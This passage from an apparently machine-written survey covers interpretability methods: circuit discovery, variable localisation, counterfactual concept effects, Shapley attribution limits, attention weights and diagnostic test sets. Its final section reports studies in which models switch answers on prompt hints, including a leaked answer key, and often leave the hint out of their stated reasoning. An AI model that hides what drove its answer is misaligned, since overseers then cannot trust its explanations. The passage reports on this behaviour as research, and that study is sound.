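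The best method overall was EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's indirect effect instead of running a separate patch for every one. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, its main version scored 0.02 (lower is better), against 0.72 for random circuits and 0.49 for exact patching of every connection. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it is so slow that they used fewer examples. Another possible reason they give is that it tests connections one at a time, although removing several together can have a different effect from the sum of the single removals. EAP-IG shares this second weakness.

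The other part tests whether methods can locate a named variable. The results below are average interchange accuracies (%) across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B. The methods in the two middle rows learn which numbers or features to swap.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 |
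| Selected numbers of the activation | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 53 | 35 |

DAS did best, which did not surprise Mueller and colleagues because it is the only method that trains its directions on the hypothesised variable. Its lead shows that it is good at producing the predicted outputs, but the comparison included no untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from variables the models already had. SAE features did no better than the raw activation values, and usually worse. This is a serious weakness for a researcher who already has a concept in mind. But the benchmark did not test whether SAEs can suggest concepts nobody had thought of, which is the main reason to train one without labels.

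No method found convincing evidence of the carry variable. The results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and DAS reached only 65 percent even in Llama's best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have such a variable, or may encode it nonlinearly. A higher score from a nonlinear map would not be enough to show that they encode it, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that some map will find a carry variable in any network that adds correctly and meets the other assumptions. To be convincing evidence, the map would also have to fail on an untrained network and work for numbers that weren't used to fit it.

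## Counterfactual texts and the effect of a concept on the output

Patching requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for the largest commercial models. But anyone who can send text to a model can change the text and compare the outputs.

### Three reasons to edit a text

Calderon and Reichart group three kinds of edit together, although researchers make them for different purposes. Suppose a model gives the review "The lobster was excellent but the waiter was rude" three stars out of five.

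To find out what would have been enough for a four-star prediction, a researcher looks for the smallest edit that produces one, which might be replacing "rude" with "busy". In an adversarial attack, the researcher looks for an edit that changes the prediction even though a human reader would consider it irrelevant, such as a misspelling of "excellent". To measure the effect of a concept, the researcher chooses the edit before seeing any output, for example making the waiter friendly, and records the rating whether or not it changes.

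People keep minimal edits and attacks because they changed the prediction, so averaging the changes from many of them would not show how much service usually affects the model's prediction. Only edits chosen in advance can show that, and the rest of this section covers them.

### Individual and average effects

In a medical trial, statisticians write $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ for the outcomes that patient $i$ would have with and without the treatment. These are potential outcomes, and nobody ever observes both. For a language model, the treatment is the value of a concept and the outcome is the model's output. Let $x_i(c)$ be the text that writer $i$ would have produced if the concept had the value $c$ and nothing else about the occasion had been different, and let $f$ be the model. The individual causal concept effect of changing the concept from $c$ to $c'$ is

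$$\text{ICaCE}_i = f(x_i(c')) - f(x_i(c))$$

and the causal concept effect is its average over all the texts:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_i(c'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_i(c))\big]$$

In Pearl's notation, the average effect is $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)]$.

Here are three invented reviews, with the rating a model might give each one before and after an edit that reverses the quality of the service:

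| Review as written | Rating as written | Rating with service reversed | Effect of good service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb lobster and a friendly waiter" | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| "Lovely pasta, kind staff" | 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| "Cold soup and a rude waiter" | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

The average effect of good service is (1.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 1.0 star. Someone who compared only the reviews as written would get a very different number. The two with good service average 4.7 stars and the one with bad service has 1.4, a difference of 3.3. Most of that comes from the food, which was good wherever the service was good. (Real classifiers usually return a probability for each star rating, so each effect is a list of five differences rather than a single number.)

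*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that the usual problem of causal inference remains even though a neural network is deterministic and fully observable. We can get the network's rating of any text as often as we like, but we don't have the counterfactual text. For example, nobody knows what a diner who was served cold soup would have written if the waiter had been friendly.

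### Where the missing text comes from

Researchers can pay people to write the edited versions, which is slow and expensive, or have a language model write them. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each concept to whatever it influences. The graph is used to write a prompt that specifies which concept the language model should change and which confounders it should keep fixed. Mediators, which the concept influences and which in turn influence the text, may change unless the researcher wants to exclude their contribution.

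Matching avoids writing anything. The researcher searches a collection $D$ for a real text that has the desired value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original:

$$m(x) = \underset{x' \in D(C=c')}{\arg\max}\; s\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\phi$ turns a text into a vector and $s$ measures how similar two vectors are. The match for "Cold soup and a rude waiter" might be "Stale bread, but the waitress was sweet". Somebody actually wrote the matched text, but it also differs from the original in ways that have nothing to do with service. Averaging over several matches reduces the effect of these other differences. Gat and colleagues also trained their own $\phi$. It places a text close to its generated counterfactuals and to reviews that agree with it on the other concepts, and far from texts in which the wrong concept has changed. They report that matching can be up to 1,000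 times faster than generation.

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, leave the text alone and retrain the model's representation. They fine-tune a model such as BERT with a form of adversarial removal, while other tasks preserve information about likely confounders. A new classifier $f'$ then learns to make predictions from the new representation $\phi'$, and the estimated effect is

$$f'(\phi'(x)) - f(\phi(x))$$

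This compares two separately trained classifiers, so some of the difference may come from the retraining. The method can also only remove a concept, so it can estimate what would happen if a review didn't mention service, but not if bad service became good.

In most of this work, people decide what counts as a change in the concept. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) instead treats the language model as a set of structural equations. Its method takes a string the model has produced and generates the counterfactual version that would have resulted from an intervention on the model. This is suited to studying how an intervention changes what a model writes, whereas the effects in this section concern how a model responds to text written by others.

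### CEBaB

To compare explanation methods, researchers need cases where they know the effect. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created such cases in *CEBaB* from 2,299 OpenTable reviews. Crowdworkers edited each review to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled every text for each of the four aspects, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99 percent of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one.

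The human ratings give the effect of each aspect on people, and running a classifier on the same texts gives its effect on the classifier. The table shows both effects for a change from negative to positive, where the classifier is a version of BERT trained to predict the stars.

| Aspect | Effect on human ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
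| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider BERT's responses well aligned with people's, and the concepts rank in the same order by size of effect. But BERT responded to service about 45 percent more strongly than people did. An explanation of BERT has to reproduce the size of BERT's response, even where it differs from people's.

They tested six published methods, each of which had to predict BERT's effects without seeing the edited texts. The methods included CausaLM; INLP, the erasure method behind amnesic probing; and TCAV, which measures how the output responds to a small push along a probe's direction. The baseline, a crude form of matching, predicted the labels the edited review should have, picked a real review with those labels at random, and compared BERT's output for that review with its output for the original.

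The baseline did best overall at predicting both the direction and the size of the effects. INLP matched it when only direction was scored, and a regression on the predicted labels achieved a top score on one of the measures. However, the baseline and the regression had the aspect's new value and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV and CausaLM had neither. INLP and CausaLM were also at a disadvantage whenever the edit reversed an aspect, since they can only remove it. These methods did badly at predicting the effect of a specified edit partly because several of them were not designed for that task.

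### Generated or matched texts

Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to compare generation with matching. They explained five classifiers: three small BERT-type models and two versions of Llama 2 from 2023. They scored each method by the distance between its estimated effect and the effect measured with the human edits, averaged over three distance measures and 24 changes of aspect.

| Source of the counterfactual text | Error with one text | Error averaging ten texts |
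|---|---|---|
| Small model (T5) trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with Gat and colleagues' encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted labels, CEBaB's baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generating counterfactuals worked much better than matching. The baseline that had beaten the published methods, which used one review matched on labels, was only a little better than using a random review and worse than averaging ten random reviews. Adding the human-written edits to the collection reduced the error of the paper's own matching method to 0.09, because the encoder could be used to identify good counterfactuals but the original collection rarely contained any.

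But the scoring favours generation, because the reference texts are themselves human edits of a review. T5 was trained on thousands of other human edits from the same dataset, and ChatGPT also edits the original rather than looking for another text. A low error shows that these models edit reviews much as crowdworkers do. The effect measured from the models' edits is therefore right only if the crowdworkers' edits also give the right effect.

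Gat and colleagues built a second test from tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite tweets as if the writer had a different age, gender or job, and treated the results as the true counterfactuals. Generation again had a lower average error than their matching method, 0.39 compared with 0.59. This result has the same weakness, because one OpenAI model generated the texts being tested and another wrote the reference texts.

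### When correlations rank concepts wrongly

Often people want to know only which of two concepts matters more, not the exact size of either effect. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method $S$ order-faithful if its average scores put any two changes of concept in the same order as their true effects:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}(C_1) > \text{CaCE}(C_2)$$

A method that relies on correlations can easily fail this test. Let food $F$, decor $D$ and service be +1 when good and −1 when bad, each equally often, and let the model's rating be

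$$y = 3 + F + 0.3D$$

Service isn't in the formula, so its effect is zero, while good decor adds 0.6 stars. Suppose service matches the food in 90 percent of reviews and decor is independent of both. Then $F$ averages 0.8 when service is good and −0.8 when it is bad, so reviews with good service get 1.6 more stars on average than those with bad service. Simply comparing these averages would make service seem much more important than decor, even though service has no effect on the model's output.

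A researcher with food labels could correct for this. Gat and colleagues' theorem covers cases in which nobody has recorded the confounder, and the argument for its negative half goes like this:

1. A non-causal method, as they define it, calculates its scores from the observed texts, the model's outputs and the labels for the concept under study.
2. For any process that generates texts, they construct a slightly different one with an unobserved confounder, along with another model to explain. The non-causal method produces the same scores as before.
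3. They choose the confounder so that the true order of two effects is reversed.
4. The method gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

According to the positive half of the theorem, methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. In the proof, the model's output for an approximate counterfactual equals its output for the true one plus an error that averages zero. The average score therefore equals the true effect, so the method must rank effects in the correct order.

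The negative half of the theorem shows that a non-causal method has no guarantee, but not how often such methods fail in practice. The positive half depends heavily on the assumption about errors. If ChatGPT makes the whole review more enthusiastic whenever it edits the review to describe better service, its errors will all be in the same direction, and generating more versions will not remove them. Unobserved confounders are also a problem, because the person writing the prompt can't ask a language model to keep something fixed without knowing about it. The theorem therefore supports using counterfactuals that are right on average, but whether a particular editor produces them has to be tested.

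### What the difference assumes

To interpret the change in output as the effect of a concept, a researcher has to assume three things:

- the edit changed that concept and nothing else
- the model could plausibly meet the edited text in use
- it is clear what "everything else" includes.

The labels in CEBaB test the first assumption only for the four aspects, not for tone, length or vividness, and many of the crowdworkers' edits changed a large part of the review. Someone who replaces "rude waiter" with "the most charming waiter in town" improves the service described but also makes the language more emotional. One check is to make the review's language similarly emotional without changing the service. If the rating moves about as much, the wording was responsible.

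The plausibility of a counterfactual text matters because a model can respond unusually to implausible text. For example, a careless edit can produce a review that praises the table service at a takeaway counter. The model's output for that review is poor evidence of how it treats service in reviews that people write.

The last assumption is different, because better editing doesn't help if the researcher hasn't decided what to keep fixed.

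### A CV with a different gender

Suppose a company uses a language model to score CVs, and an auditor wants to know how the applicant's gender affects the score. The auditor could change "Michael" to "Michelle", adjust the pronouns and leave the rest alone. But if gender affects people's education and careers, Michelle might have had a different CV. The auditor could then ask what score the model would have given that CV.

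Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, specify such a dependence exactly for a collection of artificial CVs. In their causal graph, gender influences education directly and everything else through education. They code each concept as a number, and the level of education is

$$E = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon\big)$$

where $R$ stands for race, $A$ for age group, $G$ for gender (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that represents everything else about the applicant. Similar equations determine work experience, certificates and the applicant's overall quality. These equations are hypothetical. Statistics on the US workforce inspired them, but the researchers don't claim that they describe it.

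A white man ($R = 2$) aged 33 to 44 ($A = 1$) with noise of 0.1 has an education value of 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. If we change only his gender and keep the noise, the value is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. The change then affects the other equations. With noise of 0.45 for experience, 0.1 for quality and average values elsewhere, experience drops from 11–25 years to 6–10 years, and the applicant loses a professional certificate and goes from "recommended" to "potential hire".

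Changing only the name measures a direct effect, and changing everything that follows from gender measures the total effect. The mediators here are facts about the applicant, not components of the network. If a model's scores don't depend on names or pronouns but are higher for applicants with master's degrees, the direct effect is zero, yet the total effect in this artificial world is to the woman's disadvantage. The direct effect is needed to check whether the model treats equally qualified men and women alike, and the total effect to study whether it passes on earlier inequality. If either is reported simply as "the effect of gender", readers may not know which was measured.

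Changing the name on a CV from "Michael" to "Michelle" may also suggest a different age or social background, and it requires decisions about the rest of the CV. If the CV mentions captaining the men's rowing team, keeping that line would be odd, and changing it to the women's team seems harmless. But a post in the Society of Women Engineers has no obvious male equivalent, so changing a woman's CV to a man's means either keeping a clue to her gender or changing an achievement.

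Gat and colleagues show how to prompt a language model for counterfactual texts that capture either the direct or the total effect of a concept. They gave GPT-4 a patient's description of a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, in a setting where coughing can make the throat sore. For the direct effect of the cough, they asked for a weaker cough with the other symptoms unchanged. For the total effect, they kept only the loss of taste fixed and told GPT-4 that the cough could affect the throat. They report that in the second case GPT-4 sometimes changed the sore throat and sometimes failed to account for the cough's effect on it. They recommend generating several versions, but acknowledge that the share in which a milder cough comes with a less sore throat may not match the share among real patients. Generating more versions will not correct that mismatch.

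### A benchmark with known counterfactuals

Because Toker and colleagues defined the process that generates their texts, they can compute what would have happened if a concept had a different value. For every CV, they draw the concept values from the equations and store the noise. They also draw a template for the structure and a persona with details such as the applicant's motivation, and GPT-4o writes the CV from these. To create the counterfactual, they keep the noise, template and persona, change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They set GPT-4o to always pick the most probable token so that it adds no untracked randomness.

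The benchmark also contains interviews with nurses, which a model uses to predict whether the nurse has experienced violence at work, and medical forum posts, which it uses to predict a disease. The three datasets have 3,247 pairs of original and counterfactual texts in total, and the texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues explained five models, none newer than 2024. They trained three of them on the artificial data and gave the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, only instructions.

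The table gives each method's average error (lower is better) and its order score, which is the share of comparisons in which the method ranks two concept changes in the right order. Guessing would score about half, ignoring ties.

| How the method estimates the effect | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
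| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals generated by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure with LEACE (medical posts and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Generated counterfactuals did worse than every form of matching, which reverses Gat and colleagues' result. They also ordered the concepts no better than chance. Toker and colleagues argue that generation had looked good on CEBaB because people and language models edit texts in similar ways. On their own benchmark, imitating a human editor isn't enough, because the correct answer depends on the equations.

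That explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that the test puts generation at a disadvantage. Gemini had no information showing that being a man adds 0.4 to education in this particular world, while the matching methods draw on texts from that world and so benefit from its regularities. An auditor of a real CV screener would often lack a set of gender-labelled CVs generated by the same process as the ones under test.

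The comparison of prompts supports the same conclusion. For their main results, Toker and colleagues used a prompt that keeps confounders fixed and lets mediators change, which they describe as the best of four. In their own comparison on the CVs, however, a prompt that keeps every other concept fixed had a lower error (0.54 versus 0.57) and a better order score (0.58 versus 0.54). It did better than leaving Gemini to guess how the mediators would change, even though it targets the direct effect and the benchmark measures the total effect.

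The winning method's encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the classifiers it explains, and one of those classifiers is also a DeBERTa model. The method's error was only 0.16 for that classifier but 0.48 for GPT-4o, barely better than the 0.52 from matching on concept probabilities. So the method may work partly because its encoder resembles the model under study, and it works much less well for a large model that had no training on the task.

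The counterfactuals are exact only in the sense that the equations, the fixed texts and GPT-4o determine them. GPT-4o writes each version from scratch, so other details can change. In one example, changing a male nurse to a female one also moved the nurse from a psychiatric department to intensive care. The name "James" disappeared, two pairs of neighbouring questions swapped places, and the nurse no longer claimed to have first trained for a higher licence. No equation required these other changes. They are part of the effect as the benchmark defines it, but few people would include them in the effect of gender.

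Thirteen annotators also checked a sample of the texts. They could find or infer 94 percent of the intended concept values overall, but only 85 percent in the CVs. They then rated whether each pair could be the same person in a parallel world with one concept changed, and the CVs scored 4.07 out of 5, the lowest of the three datasets.

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responds to each concept, by adding up the absolute changes in its predicted probabilities. On the CVs, GPT-4o scored 0.21 for gender, while the equations implied 0.37 and the trained DeBERTa model scored 0.43. They suggest that developers trained GPT-4o to respond less to demographic details. But GPT-4o was not trained on data from this world, so there was no reason to expect it to reproduce the equations. It also had the lowest score of the five models for general weakness, a symptom that developers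 had no such reason to suppress. In the interviews with nurses, it was the model most sensitive to race, scoring 0.72 when the equations implied 0.48.

These scores are total effects, so they can't show whether GPT-4o discriminates by gender. The female version of a CV may list a lower degree, and GPT-4o may be responding to that.

### The same effects from different mechanisms

Suppose all these difficulties were solved and a researcher knew the exact effect of service on a model's rating of every review. That would still leave open how the model works. Consider two models that read reviews in which food $F$ and service $S$ are each good (+1) or bad (−1). Model A gives food and service separate scores and adds them:

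$$y = 3 + 1.2F + 0.5S$$

Model B has memorised four ratings, one for each combination:

| | Good service | Bad service |
|---|---|---|
| Good food | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Bad food | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Model A and Model B produce identical ratings for every review, and in both, good service adds exactly one star, so a researcher cannot distinguish them by editing the text. Model A computes a separate service score, which a researcher could take from one review and patch into another. Model B has no such score to patch, and the researcher can discover this only by looking at the activations.

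## Feature scores, test sets, written explanations and self-explaining models

Someone whose loan application a model has just rejected wants to know which parts of that application mattered, so an average concept effect is little use to them. Feature attribution, the most common family of methods, addresses this by giving every word a score.

### Dividing a score between two words

Suppose a model gives favourable reviews positive scores and unfavourable ones negative scores. It gives "not good" −2, "good" +3, "not" −1 and an empty text 0. How much of the −2 we attribute to "not" depends on whether "good" is already there. Adding "not" to the empty text lowers the score by 1, while adding it to "good" lowers the score by 5.

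The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over every order in which we could add the words. For word $i$ in a text $N$ of $n$ words, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. With two words there are two orders, so

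$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-1 - 0) + (-2 - 3)\big] = -3$$

$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3 - 0) + (-2 - (-1))\big] = 1$$

The two values add up to −2, the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty one.

Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They argued that among methods that add up scores, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) summarises them: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating the values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the words, which is more than a million runs for a 20-word text. Software therefore estimates them, for example by sampling subsets or fitting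 a weighted linear regression, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains.

LIME also runs the model on versions of the text with words missing. It then fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) treats this regression as the main difference from SHAP, although SHAP scores can also be estimated by regression, which makes the two methods look more alike in practice.

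Gradient methods remove nothing. They calculate how fast the output changes as the numbers in a word's vector change slightly, which describes the model only very close to the text. Integrated Gradients covers larger changes by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

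### What counts as a missing word

Shapley values need a baseline too, because the model has to receive something in place of a missing word. The calculation above deleted it. A researcher could instead replace "not" with "very" and "good" with "bad", which makes "very bad" the baseline. Suppose the model gives "very bad" −4, "not bad" +1 and "very good" +4. The same formula now gives different scores:

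| Word | Baseline: empty text | Baseline: "very bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −3 | −0.5 |
| "good" | +1 | +2.5 |
| Sum | −2 | +2 |

The model and the review are the same in both columns, but "not" is the more important word in one and hardly matters in the other. Neither column is wrong, because one divides up the difference between −2 and 0 and the other divides up the difference between −2 and −4. A report that gives scores without a baseline leaves out which difference they explain.

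### An impossibility result

The word "good" lowers this review's score, since deleting it raises the score from −2 to −1. Its Shapley value with the empty text as baseline is still +1, but only because that value also includes the 3 points that "good" adds to an empty text.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such failures are general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature.

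A model with a single input $x$ shows the problem. Completeness alone forces the score to be $f(x) - f(b)$. With the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, three simple models give:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| $3x - x^2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.89 |
| $x^2 - 2x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

A small increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, but both models have the same score. The third model's output also changes, but its score is zero.

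The theorem starts with any input, any feature and any two ways in which the output might depend on that feature nearby. Somebody has to decide from the score which of the two is true. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model could be any of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks that can represent piecewise linear functions. Then every decision rule satisfies

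$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of keeping the first when that is present. A coin toss does as well as the bound allows, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any feature score, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that score.

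This rules out three inferences from a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score alone:

- A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, which is what a rejected applicant needs to know.
- A score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature, so it cannot clear a medical model of relying on a watermark in X-rays.
- No score, whatever its size, reveals whether the output is sensitive to tiny changes in the feature. A plain gradient does reveal this.

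Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published example of the second inference, in which a study of clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the scores may still be informative about models with a known, simple structure, such as linear ones. But the paper's experiments suggest that the problem is common. For ordinary neural networks trained on real tables and images, SHAP and Integrated Gradients had close to chance accuracy in identifying the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tables, but no method did on images. The experiments did not include text. The proof is for continuous inputs, though according to the paper it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

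Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, a researcher can measure how deleting "good" changes the score by deleting the word and running the model again.

### Attention weights

Some networks seem to come with their own scores. In the networks that Jain and Wallace (2019) studied in *Attention is not Explanation*, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and computes an activation $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer then combines them:

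$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and the output depends only on $h_\alpha$. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the brightest words as the reasons for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explained the output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.37, and the correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. On posts about baseball and hockey, both were below 0.15. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the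 new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was 0.01 with both. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

In a recurrent network, however, the activation for "was" also contains information about neighbouring words, so a large weight on "was" may still carry information about "waste" into the prediction. In the paper's simpler network, where each activation depended on a single word, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65, which fits this explanation.

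Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accept the correlations but object to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own:

1. They trained networks with all weights equal. On two news datasets this hardly reduced performance, so those datasets cannot show whether attention explains anything.
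2. They trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one task with medical records they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.
3. They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context, and measured how much they helped.
4. They trained a whole network, the "adversary", to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights.

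The table gives the simpler network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, when its weights come from different sources. The first two tasks are diagnoses from hospital records, and the others use film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
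| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversarial attention weights, but these were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's and were poor guides on three of the four tasks.

The two papers use "explanation" differently. Jain and Wallace mean a faithful account of why the model produced this output, so an equally good alternative explanation counts against it. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and an account can be useful even if others are possible. Their third test supports this weaker meaning by showing that the weights pick out words that help with the task. But a good list of medical terms might also help the simpler network, and such a list would contain no information about how the original network works.

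Later results were mixed as well. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not train adversaries with clearly different attention weights for question answering or natural language inference. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts that Serrano and Smith removed words to see how soon the decision changed, and found that attention multiplied by its gradient was a better guide to importance than attention alone. The original dispute concerned a single attention layer just before the output. A transformer has many attention layers, and the later ones combine activations that earlier ones have already mixed, so its weights are even harder to read as scores for words.

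### Test sets that isolate a shortcut

Diagnostic sets explain a model's behaviour on a whole class of texts. Calderon and Reichart count them among the oldest techniques for analysing language systems, with examples from 1990. A well-known one is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for natural language inference. They suspected that models decide whether one sentence follows from another by using three shortcuts:

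| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| all its words occur in the first | The judge was praised by the lawyer | The judge praised the lawyer |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The pilot near the nurse laughed | The nurse laughed |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the chef resigned, the waiter celebrated | The chef resigned |

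These shortcuts usually give the right answer in ordinary test data, so a model can score well by using them without understanding the sentences. HANS contains many sentence pairs on which the shortcuts fail. Such a test also needs pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, or a model could pass by always answering "no".

Models trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS. McCoy and colleagues take this to suggest that the models had adopted the shortcuts. The result shows that BERT answered as if it were using them, but not what happened inside the model. BERT might not have represented who praised whom, or it might have represented this correctly and given it too little weight. Hewitt and Manning's probes recovered syntax trees from BERT in the same year, which makes the second possibility plausible, although they probed BERT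 before it was trained on the sentence pairs. To decide between the two, a researcher has to look for the information in the model that failed and then intervene on it. Doing well on HANS wouldn't settle the cause either, since a model might rely on some other shortcut that the set doesn't cover.

### Hints that change the answer

A chatbot can give reasons for its answer when asked. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, and reasoning models are trained to write long ones. Either kind of explanation may be unfaithful.

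In 2023, Turpin and colleagues devised a test of whether models' written explanations include what influenced their answers, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added cues to the prompt that pushed models of the time towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models followed these cues and never mentioned them in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models released that year. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

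Young extended the test to 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, as follows:

1. Ask the model one of 498 multiple-choice questions and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the chain of thought depends openly on the hint.

In the 10,276 cases that remained, the models disclosed the hint 69.7 percent of the time. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended on the kind of hint:

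| Hint | Disclosed (%) |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 |

These rates depend on the hint and the judge as well as the model. Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge. A second judging method, which began with a search for key phrases, raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, it raised the rate from 53.9 to 97.3 percent, presumably because many chains mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason.

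Models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and the prompt asked only for a choice. Either way, users who see only the answer miss the information.

### Why omission and plausibility count differently

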